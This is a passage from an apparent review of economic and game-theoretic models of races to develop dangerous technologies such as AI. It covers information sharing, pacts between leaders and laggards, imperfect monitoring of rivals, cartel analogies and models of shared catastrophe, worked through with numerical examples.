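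Firms also hide failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safer line with a smaller prize. A firm that hits the dead end switches without telling its rival, which keeps wasting effort on the risky line. If the risky line is sound, the less productive firm may still become discouraged by a long period without news and abandon it too early. Public information would remove both losses.

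Firms have an incentive to hide failures only because the safer line is worth something. Even a small value is enough, since a firm gets a head start on that line while its rival is stuck on the dead end. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a third party that collects payments from both firms in advance and rewards whichever firm reports a dead end. Under this scheme, both firms report promptly and choose research lines efficiently.

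In these models, faster discovery is a gain because the invention itself harms no one. With a dangerous technology, the same disclosures would make the danger arrive sooner unless they also made the technology safer.

### When published failures speed up investment

Sharing negative results can lead firms to invest too soon. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models two players who watch for faults in a project of unknown quality. Each decides when to make an irreversible investment, and only the first to invest in a good project earns anything. If both must publish any fault they find, the lack of published faults is evidence that the project is sound. Players who learn only from their own tests have to wait longer to become equally confident.

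Suppose the project has an even chance of being good, investment costs 80 per cent of the prize, and each player would find a fault in a bad project at a rate of 0.1 a month. With public results, the players become 80 per cent confident that the project is good after 6.9 months if neither has found a fault. They invest then because they fear being beaten, even though their expected profit is zero. With private results, neither player can reach 80 per cent on its own evidence before 13.9 months. Each player must also consider that its rival may be holding back because the rival has found a fault, so it may wait even longer.

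Expected profit is zero whether results are public or private, because competition eliminates the players' gains from better information. A regulator who minds failed investments more than the players do will prefer private results, because players then invest later. Paying players to publish faults does not restore this delay. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should first weaken winner-takes-all competition and only then promote openness. Public results are more likely to be better when the second player to invest also earns a substantial reward.

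A race for a dangerous technology could have the same problem if developers shared reports of faults. Rivals would learn about a particular danger from each report, but a month without reports would make everyone more confident. Sharing would make the race safer if developers used the extra evidence to avoid bad systems rather than to release systems sooner.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

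A leader can also offer to share some of its technology if the laggard stops competing for the most dangerous part. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a pact between two states that accumulate knowledge through research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Any state that does research may also cause an accident that harms both.

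Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. Under the grim rule that enforces the exchange, the race resumes for good if the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research.

The pact holds only at some gaps between the leader and the laggard. If the laggard is too close, it prefers to try to overtake. If the laggard is too far behind, the leader may stop sharing because it has little to fear from a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep the pact at a gap of two discoveries, but the laggard breaks it at a gap of one and the leader breaks it at three or more.

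In that example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction is only 1, the leader breaks the pact whatever the gap, so higher stakes make this pact easier to keep. A large gap always prevents a race if everyday discoveries are worth little, because a state far behind gives up or accepts the pact, but no gap prevents a race if those discoveries are worth too much.

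The pact makes the race safer without slowing the leader. In the example, the leader makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and one discovery in ten is the final breakthrough, so the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. A second state doing research would hasten it only while level with the leader, when it would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 4 to 6.4 per cent per period. The pact halves the expected harm from accidents, from 0.5 to 0.25 per state in each period, because only one state experiments.

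Paying the laggard money to stop research may not work where sharing technology would. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it resumes research before its threat to do so becomes worthless. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible. Money works in some other cases, such as when discoveries are rare enough that payments would last a long time.

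Stafford and Trager also tested the pact in cases where one side cannot observe the other. A laggard that can do research in secret may still comply if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are damaging. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. This version may collapse by chance, because an unlucky leader can run out of discoveries to share. Both versions hold only for some parameter values.

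Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-armed states promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The evidence on its effect is mixed. Some studies they cite found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

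### Cheaper precautions and narrower gaps

Sharing a safety method and sharing a discovery can have opposite effects, even if the developer has good intentions in both cases, as Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities shows. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent.

If the leader shares a method that halves the cost of precautions for both teams, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by half a unit. A laggard that drops its precautions then gains only half as much ground as before. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.6, which is the gap of 0.3 divided by the new cost of 0.5, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

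Suppose instead that the leader shares a discovery that raises the laggard's capability by 0.2. The gap falls to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If one publication has both effects, safety is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent, higher than if the leader had published nothing. With fixed enmity, publication reduces the risk only if it reduces the speed lost for a given level of safety by a larger proportion than it narrows the gap.

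### Safer technology can mean more use

In that calculation, someone always deploys the technology. But if competitors can wait, making the technology safer may lead them to use it earlier or in a more powerful form. This is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks when each risky act becomes less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, shows that the effect can be large enough to increase the total risk.

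In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology safely and win. The least advanced state has no weaker version to deploy.

In an example with enmity of 0.3, one state starts at the second level of knowledge and the other at the first. If the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back while the gap lasts. If the trailing state catches up, both use the weaker version, which carries a 5 per cent risk. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent.

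Suppose researchers then share a method that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent. Both states now deploy that version at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further improvements reduce the overall chance again, but it would still be about 5 per cent even if the most powerful version became almost as safe as the weaker one.

Safety research does more good if states would deploy the most powerful version anyway. States are more likely to do this when enmity is high, so a modest safety improvement is more likely to reduce the total risk between bitter rivals than between moderate ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version safer, to encourage states to use it instead.

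The disagreement with the previous calculation is therefore about what competitors would do without the safety method. Making precautions less burdensome helps if they would deploy anyway, but if danger is holding them back, a partial improvement in safety may remove their reason to wait.

### When a laggard gambles

Helping a laggard catch up can also reduce the risk, unlike sharing a discovery in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard is most dangerous when it badly wants to win and has a reasonable chance of winning with technology it barely understands. It may deploy at once because it expects to lose if it waits.

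In one example from the model, the risk of disaster falls sharply when the laggard catches up with the leader's knowledge. Enmity is 0.9, and each attempt to deploy the weaker technology has a 14 per cent chance of ending the race. For the laggard, that is an 11 per cent chance of disaster and a 3 per cent chance of victory. The leader understands the technology better, so its chances are 1 per cent and 13 per cent. If knowledge advances by one level with probability 0.01 per period, both states deploy and the overall risk of disaster is about 41 per cent. If the laggard reaches the leader's level of knowledge, both can deploy the same technology with a 1 per cent risk of disaster per attempt, and the overall risk falls to about 7 per cent.

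With enmity of 0.5, the laggard would rather wait than gamble, and the overall risk is about 7 per cent whether or not it catches up. More generally, Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, catching up increases the risk, because a state that had stayed out starts to deploy.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a discovery that increases the laggard's capability improves its chance of winning but does not make any given level of performance safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a discovery also works as a safety method, because a state that knows more can achieve the same performance with less danger. Sharing is most promising when the recipient already has a usable technology but lacks the knowledge to control it.

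Sharing with a state that is too far behind to compete may give it just enough capability to gamble. Stafford and colleagues also warn about secrets leaking quickly. A state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to deploy its technology before its rival catches up, even if another year of research would have made it safer.

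## Repeated races in which conduct is observed with error

Permanent retaliation, the grim-trigger rule that enforces Stafford and Trager's pact, works as intended only if each developer can tell whether the other has broken the pact. A developer may fail to notice that a rival is rushing, or may wrongly conclude that it is, and these errors affect a race in different ways.

### Missed offences and false alarms

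The rule sustains care when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, if every move is visible and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are those used earlier (5 for rushing alone, 3 for joint care, 1 for joint rushing and 0 for being careful alone). A developer that rushes gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, and those later losses have a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ).

Now suppose that a rush sets off an alarm with probability q, that both developers hear it, and that careful work never sets it off. A developer that rushes for one round still gains 2, but it now suffers the later losses only with probability q. Care holds when

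q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detecting a rush is enough. The chance must be at least 67 per cent at δ = 0.6, and 100 per cent at δ = 0.5. Patient developers therefore don't need reliable monitoring. As long as the condition holds, an imperfect alarm does not lower their payoffs, because nobody rushes and the alarm never sounds.

False alarms make the race less valuable to both developers. Let δ be 0.9 and q be 0.5, and suppose the alarm also sounds in 5 per cent of the rounds in which both developers are careful. Let V be the value of the race to each developer while both are still careful. Each gets 3 now. The next round is again worth V with probability 0.95, and otherwise both rush forever, which is worth 10. So V = 3 + 0.9(0.95V + 0.05 × 10), which makes V about 23.8, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms. A developer that rushes for one round expects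 5 + 0.9(0.5V + 0.5 × 10), or about 20.2, so each still does better by being careful. But the first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average, and from then on both developers rush although neither has cheated.

False alarms also make cheating more tempting, since a developer has less to lose if the arrangement will probably collapse anyway. If f is the false-alarm rate, care can be sustained when the detection rate q is at least (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. In the example, this raises the minimum detection rate from 11 to 21 per cent. With these payoffs, a more sensitive alarm makes care easier to sustain only if it adds more than two percentage points of detection for each extra percentage point of false alarms.

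### Punishment that ends

Rushing forever is a heavy response to a signal that is often wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out a milder one for cartels. A cartel resembles a careful race in one respect: each member gains by secretly producing more than its share, but all of them lose if everyone does it. (Customers would like the cartel to fail, of course, whereas outsiders have every reason to want careful developers to succeed.)

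In Green and Porter's model, firms see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time (a price war), then cut back again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and the arrangement holds when these two effects balance.

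No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every firm can infer that a low price means weak demand. The firms still respond to a low price with a price war. If they didn't, a firm could overproduce without being punished, and the firms would stop limiting their output. Once a price war begins, no firm gains by limiting its output while the others do not.

The same device works in the race with false alarms. At δ = 0.9, four rounds of joint rushing after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, while three are slightly too few. The race is then worth 27.3 to each developer instead of 23.8, and both rush in about one round in six. A spell of rushing therefore doesn't prove that anyone broke the agreement or that the agreement has failed. Green and Porter made this point against economists who took recurring price wars as a sign that firms had tried and failed to collude. A price war costs a cartel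 only money, but four rounds of joint rushing with a dangerous technology might cause the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Greater patience does not remove this loss. A rush raises the chance of an alarm by 45 percentage points, so a punishment must lower the rusher's payoff by at least 2/0.45, or 4.4, to cancel the gain of 2 from rushing. Careful developers set off the same punishment in 5 per cent of rounds, which lowers their average payoff by at least 0.22 per round, to at most 2.78 under a rule of this kind.

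The loss arises because the alarm does not identify who cheated, so both developers have to suffer. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) shows when players can avoid this loss. If the public evidence distinguishes cheating by one player from cheating by another, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the race, a suspected developer could make amends by staying careful for a while as the other rushes. Together they would then earn 5 per round, compared with 2 when both rush. Evidence about which developer cut corners can therefore be more useful than further evidence that one of them did.

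Green and Porter also note that a cartel may do best to restrict output a little less than a monopolist would. Each firm then has less to gain by cheating, so price wars can be rarer and shorter. Developers in the same position might do better with a moderate safety standard that they can keep than with a strict one that they must enforce through frequent punishment.

### Tit-for-tat, generosity and contrition

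*Tit-for-tat* is a simpler rule, under which a developer starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move. It punishes for only one round, but it performs badly when moves are misread. Suppose A mistakes B's care for haste. A rushes in the next round, and B copies this in the round after, when A has returned to care. They keep taking turns to rush, with an average payoff of 2.5 each, until another misreading either restores joint care or sets both of them rushing. Over a long race, all four combinations of moves occur equally often and the average payoff falls to 2.25. This holds however rare the errors are, because rarer errors only make each pattern last longer.

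A developer can be *generous*, letting some apparent offences pass. If each misreads the other 5 per cent of the time and ignores one apparent rush in five, their average payoff rises to 2.84. At this level of generosity, a rush raises the chance of retaliation in the next round from 4 to 76 per cent, and retaliation takes 3 points from a developer that has returned to care. So even a very patient developer gains 2 points from a rush and loses about 2.2 on average. If each ignored more than about one apparent rush in four, an occasional rush would bring a net gain.

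Another remedy is *contrition*, in which a developer that has rushed by accident accepts one round of retaliation without replying to it, so the retaliation ends. In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested contrition and generosity in games where players sometimes made a move they did not intend. Generosity did well against strategies that made no allowance for such errors, but contrition did better when rivals' strategies allowed for them.

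Contrition helps only if the developer at fault knows it is at fault. When A misreads B's care as haste, A believes its retaliation is justified, while B sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Neither sees a reason to be contrite, so generosity is more useful in races where the errors are in observation.

Arms races add a further difficulty because states observe quantities of weapons, not a choice between two moves. George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) examines states that try to restrain each other through what they build, without a formal agreement and without knowing for certain what the other is building. Misreading alone can drive a race. Suppose two states want only to match each other, both start with 100 weapons, and each overestimates the other's arsenal by 10 per cent. Both build up to 110, then to 121, and after five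 rounds each has 161. If both ignored apparent gaps of up to 15 per cent, neither would build anything, but either could then add a few weapons without provoking a reply.

### Why better public evidence helps

These examples suggest that more accurate monitoring should always make care easier to sustain. Kandori (1992) proved a version of this in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. When the signal improves, the players can still sustain every combination of payoffs they could before, and may be able to sustain others.

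"Improves" here means "becomes more informative" in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. For example, an alarm that catches 90 per cent of rushes with 1 per cent false alarms is more informative than the alarm above, which catches 50 per cent with 5 per cent false alarms. Developers with the better alarm could imitate the worse one by ignoring 45 per cent of alarms, chosen at random, and acting as if the alarm had sounded in a random 4.5 per cent of the rounds when it did not.

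Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain Kandori's result in these terms. Players who all see the same signal can agree to act on a noisier version of it, so extra precision cannot hurt them. In the race, they can do better than ignore it:

| Alarm after a rush | False alarms | Response to an alarm | Value of the race at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | rush forever | 30 |
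| 50% | 5% | rush forever | 23.8 |
| 50% | 5% | rush for 4 rounds | 27.3 |
| 90% | 1% | rush for 2 rounds | 29.7 |

The better alarm recovers most of the loss because it rarely sounds by mistake, and because a shorter punishment is enough to deter cheating when it will probably be caught.

### When reports come too often

Kandori's result concerns the accuracy of a public signal, while *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies the timing of reports. It separates three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players are committed to an action, and a shorter delay before players receive the accumulated information. All three have the same effect when monitoring is perfect, but not when it is imperfect, in which case a delay in reporting can help players cooperate.

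Withholding results for a time can raise average payoffs, as in the race with the poorer alarm and very patient developers (δ = 0.99). If the developers hear about alarms after every round, punishing an alarm with three rounds of joint rushing is enough to deter cheating, and each developer averages 2.74 per round. Suppose instead that an inspector withholds the results for two rounds at a time, and that the developers punish only if the alarm sounded in both rounds. Careful developers then face punishment after only 0.25 per cent of these two-round periods. A single rush raises that chance to only 2.5 per cent, so the punishment has to last 66 rounds to deter cheating. Careful developers trigger it so rarely, however, that their average rises to 2.89.

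The plan would fail if the inspector published each result at once instead of delaying it. A developer that knew the alarm had been silent in the first round could then rush in the second without any risk of punishment.

This is consistent with Kandori. In his model, players' later actions do not depend on the part of a signal they ignore, so knowing that part does not help a cheat. In the two-round plan, the first result still affects whether punishment follows, so a developer that learns it early can use it to decide whether to cheat.

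Delay helps only if the players are very patient. At δ = 0.9, the two-round plan fails even if the penalty is rushing forever. Delay also has a different drawback when development itself creates a shared hazard, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### Details that help a cheat

More detailed information can also undo cooperation when players receive it privately. They can't agree to ignore this information, because no one can check whether a player is acting on it.

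Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of better information in a cartel. It helps firms detect cheating, adapt the agreed prices to market conditions, and choose the best time to cheat. They studied cartels whose members each keep to a home market, and found conditions under which only the third effect remains. Each firm can always tell when a rival has entered its home market, and needs no information about other markets to set its own price. More precise information about rivals' prices and sales therefore only helps a firm choose the most profitable time to enter a rival's market, so firms that have it must be more patient to sustain the agreement than firms that know less.

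Suppose instead that the gain from rushing alone is 3 in half of all rounds, when the rival is stuck on a long safety test, and 1 in the other half. Developers always detect a rival's rush afterwards. If they cannot see what stage their rivals have reached, the expected gain is 2 and care holds if δ is at least 0.5, as before. If they can see it, each will be tempted to wait for a round in which the gain is 3, so care holds only if δ is at least 0.6. If δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, publishing progress reports would therefore cause care to break down.

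Several real cartels hid such details from their own members. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how the makers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its sales. The firms saw only the total, so each could work out its own market share but not the others'. The makers of copper plumbing tubes reported their figures to a statistical bureau, which returned only totals. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, examines a group of firms that rigged auctions. When the group feared defection, it hid the planned winning bid from the firms that were meant to lose, so a defector could not be sure of undercutting it.

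These cases show that some cartels valued privacy, but not that privacy kept them from breaking up. Sugaya and Wolitzky call their case evidence suggestive, and report only a weak statistical association between dividing markets and sharing coarse information.

In most races, better information will both expose cheating and help a cheater decide when to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which both effects depend on a single level of precision. With no precision, a firm that invades its rival's market is caught only if it succeeds, so a failed attempt goes unpunished. With perfect precision, a firm can wait until it knows the invasion will succeed. At levels in between, it may be caught without gaining anything. Collusion therefore requires the least patience at an intermediate level. That level is lower when market conditions change slowly, because what a firm has learned about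 its rival stays useful for longer.

They also found that privacy can help where market conditions never change. The agreement itself may require a firm to alternate between high and low prices, and a rival that knows the pattern can choose the best time to break the agreement. This example is fragile, since their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149.

Developers who want to sustain care therefore have a reason to reveal whether they are complying without revealing when cutting corners would be advantageous. For example, an inspector could announce whether each developer had completed its safety tests but not how close each was to a release. This works only if compliance is easy to certify. If a developer has to study a rival's work in detail to judge its care, it will also learn when cutting corners would be advantageous.

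### A repeated race with a finish line

In all these games, a developer that suffers from a rival's haste can retaliate or adjust in later rounds. A race for a decisive technology may leave no time to respond. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a repeated race that ends when somebody wins.

A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and pays a cost c in each. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The two share an income b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything to a setback with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. Unsafe work is detected with a fixed probability each round, and a developer caught working unsafely loses its income for that round.

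Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit-for-tat. Developers belong to a population, usually of 100, and meet in pairs. They tend to copy whoever has earned more per round rather than calculate an equilibrium, and occasionally one tries a different strategy at random. Here, unsafe work "spreads" if one unsafe developer is more likely to take over a safe population than one safe developer is to take over an unsafe one.

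In a short race for a large prize, the income from each round hardly matters. Take half the prize, divided by W, as the unit of payoff. Two safe developers then get 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize but finish s times as fast, and they keep it with probability 1 − p, so each gets s(1 − p). Safe work is better for both when 1 exceeds s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2s(1 − p), and the safe one gets almost nothing. To find which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues compare how each does in total against one safe and one unsafe rival. Safe work earns 1 + 0 and unsafe work earns 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), so safe work spreads when

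p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Both boundaries check out. With s = 1.5, they are 0.33 and 0.78, and between them unsafe work spreads although everyone would do better if all were safe. Some values show how the game changes with the risk of a setback:

| Risk of setback p | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Better for both | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | safe | unsafe |
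| 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | safe | unsafe |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | safe | safe |

At a risk of 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7, it is a trust dilemma, but unsafe work still spreads because a safe developer loses so much against an unsafe one.

Tit-for-tat does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer is careful in the first round, falls behind, and never catches up because it and its unsafe rival then work at the same speed. Detection does not help either, because a developer caught working unsafely loses a round's income but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues found the same when the developer also lost the income from several later rounds. A penalty that could take away the prize would work. At s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, safe work would spread if an unsafe winner had at least a 45 per cent chance of forfeiting the prize.

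More competitors make the problem worse. With N teams, the lower boundary stays the same, but the upper boundary rises to 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.94 for five teams, compared with 0.78 for two. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe teams.

The lower boundary depends on how Han and colleagues count payoffs. They average earnings over the rounds that a race lasts, so an unsafe pair that finishes in two thirds of the time a safe pair takes earns its prize at one and a half times the rate. Averaging suits companies that go straight on to another race. If the technology can be won only once and winning it earlier has no value in itself, the factor s drops out. Safe work is then better for both at any risk above zero, which removes the range of risks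 in which haste is better. Unsafe work spreads up to a risk of two thirds.

In a very long race, the income from each round outweighs the prize, and monitoring strongly affects whether safe conduct spreads. With an income of 4, a safety cost of 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of detection, always-safe developers spread against unsafe ones only if the risk of a setback exceeds 0.64. If there is an even chance of detecting unsafe work in each round, they spread whatever the risk of a setback.

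Tit-for-tat also does better in a long race, though probably not as well as Han and colleagues report. They find that, without detection, conditionally safe developers spread once the risk of a setback reaches 0.25. But a conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one works unsafely in nearly every round, and the paper's payoff table leaves out the resulting risk of a setback. Including that risk raises the threshold to 0.5, the same level at which safe work becomes better for both developers. The results for short races do not change, because there a conditionally safe developer never wins the prize against an unsafe one.

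Han and colleagues conclude that long races with a low risk of setbacks can have too much safety, and that less monitoring would then raise welfare, by which they mean the developers' own average payoff. They also tested a version in which a disaster destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. The boundaries for short races stayed the same, because a safe developer beaten by an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. The model has no outcome worse than ending with nothing, so it cannot represent a disaster that leaves everyone worse off than if they had lost the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has human players run a race much like this one, in which setbacks also affect only the unsafe player.

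### Competitors with unequal connections

Every developer in this population is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed. On networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few, unsafe work became less common at almost every combination of speed and risk, in both short and long races. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another.

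Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a well-connected minority of developers, because others would imitate their conduct. Their simulations used populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, so the suggestion fits an industry with many small firms better than a race among a few leading ones. When every competitor faces every other, the network is complete and the original boundaries apply.

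## Races towards a shared disaster when rivals are observed late

In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, a setback harms only the developer that cut corners. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about races in which one disaster ends both firms' profits, and the firm in front sets the risk for both. Firms can slow down and speed up again at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, while in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops developing can never restart. For both cases, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far the firms will develop the technology, and how that changes when each learns late what the other has done.

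### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a *safety threshold* represents the state of safety research. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is lower than the firms' top speed of one. Disaster cannot occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may rise with the distance from the threshold but is constant in most of the examples below.

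Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. If both pace along the threshold, profit grows at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

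both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

The hazard works like extra impatience.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ), so racing is worth more if λ is below 0.5. In general, racing is worth more if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together.

### Why low risk rules out restraint

Below that line, no agreement to pace forever can hold. A firm that races from the threshold can secure at least 1/(2 + λ) whatever its rival does. The rival cannot go faster, so the risk is the same as if both raced, and the racing firm's profits are at least as high. At a hazard of 0.4, a firm can secure 0.417 by racing, more than the 0.4 it gets from pacing.

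Both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but the result is bad for everyone else. At a constant hazard of 0.4, disaster is eventually certain and comes after 2.5 units of time on average. The firms accept this because they value a profit one unit of time away at only 5 per cent of the same profit today, and because they count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses of others would find pacing easier to sustain.

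A more dangerous technology can therefore make a race safer. At a hazard of 0.6, the same two firms can pace forever without any risk.

If firms start level on the threshold and discount the future steeply enough, joint racing is the only equilibrium outcome. Fudenberg and Koh's condition is r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β). The right-hand side is 5 in the example, so with a hazard λ of 0.4, r must exceed 4.6. At r = 3, their results rule out permanent pacing but not every arrangement between pacing and racing.

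### When both racing and pacing are stable

A second cutoff arises because a leader that slows down loses more profit if its rival keeps racing. A leader that holds to the threshold gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival also slows down, the leader recovers (1 − g)β of this. If its rival keeps racing, the leader recovers nothing, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example.

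The two cutoffs create three regions. Below a hazard of 0.5, racing in every situation is an equilibrium, but permanent pacing is not. From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, permanent pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not.

In the middle region, the firms face a trust dilemma. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If the leader keeps racing, its payoff is 0.357. If it holds to the threshold, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and the leader's payoff is 0.370 if both firms then pace but 0.346 if the rival keeps racing. The leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same once they are level.

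Above the second cutoff, a leader slows down even if its rival never will. Two firms that are exactly level can still get stuck, because neither can reduce the risk alone while the other pushes the frontier forward. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms see each other late, joint racing from a level start remains a Nash equilibrium at any hazard. (That is a weaker test than the one behind the three regions, since it doesn't ask whether the firms' plans make sense in situations they never reach.)

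Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, they fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.4. Faster research helps less if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because it also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the hazard is low. With the payoffs above, if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

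### Large leads and late starts

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms' starting position may lead them to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Firms that are level pace if they are on the threshold. If they are above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long.

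At a hazard of 0.8, their formulas imply that a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is below about 0.17. With a larger lead, it races forever. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wide gap makes the leader more careful. The leader behaves differently here because slowing down lets the rival catch up, and a leader that is further ahead has more to lose. Once the hazard reaches 1, a leader on the threshold waits however large its lead is.

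Firms with equal capabilities can also wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 0.8, they pause only if they are less than about 0.05 above the threshold, and the pause lasts at most 0.1 units of time. Further above the threshold, both do better by continuing to race, because their capabilities would remain dangerous during a long pause and they would give up growth without being any safer in the meantime.

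The grim rule does not lower the hazard at which permanent pacing becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the rule sustains permanent pacing from the threshold only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms. This condition gives the same cutoff as the first one.

However, threats and promises can also support riskier arrangements. If r + λ is below α in the middle region, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This could happen, for example, at r = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6. The best agreement for the firms may therefore risk a disaster.

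### A lag before rivals find out

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal model stays hidden for a detection lag L, after which the firm deploys it. The model earns nothing and creates no risk until it is deployed.

Suppose both firms pace under the grim rule. A firm that secretly speeds up gets a head start of length L before its rival responds. While its deployed models pull ahead, its profit grows at α − βg, or 1.5, so it discounts this period at a net rate of k = 3 + λ − 1.5, or 1.5 + λ. Afterwards, both race and the net rate is 2 + λ, but the firm keeps a permanent lead of (1 − g)L. Adding the two periods gives the value of cheating:

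B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(k + 0.5).

Pacing holds as long as B(L) is at most 0.4. Setting the two equal gives

e^(−kL) = (1/k − 0.4) / (1/k − 1/(k + 0.5)).

At a hazard of 0.8, k is 2.3 and the right-hand side is (0.4348 − 0.4)/(0.4348 − 0.3571), or 0.448, so the longest lag that permits pacing is −ln(0.448)/2.3, or about 0.35. At a hazard of 0.6, k is 2.1, the right-hand side is 0.832, and the longest lag is about 0.09.

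| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | any |

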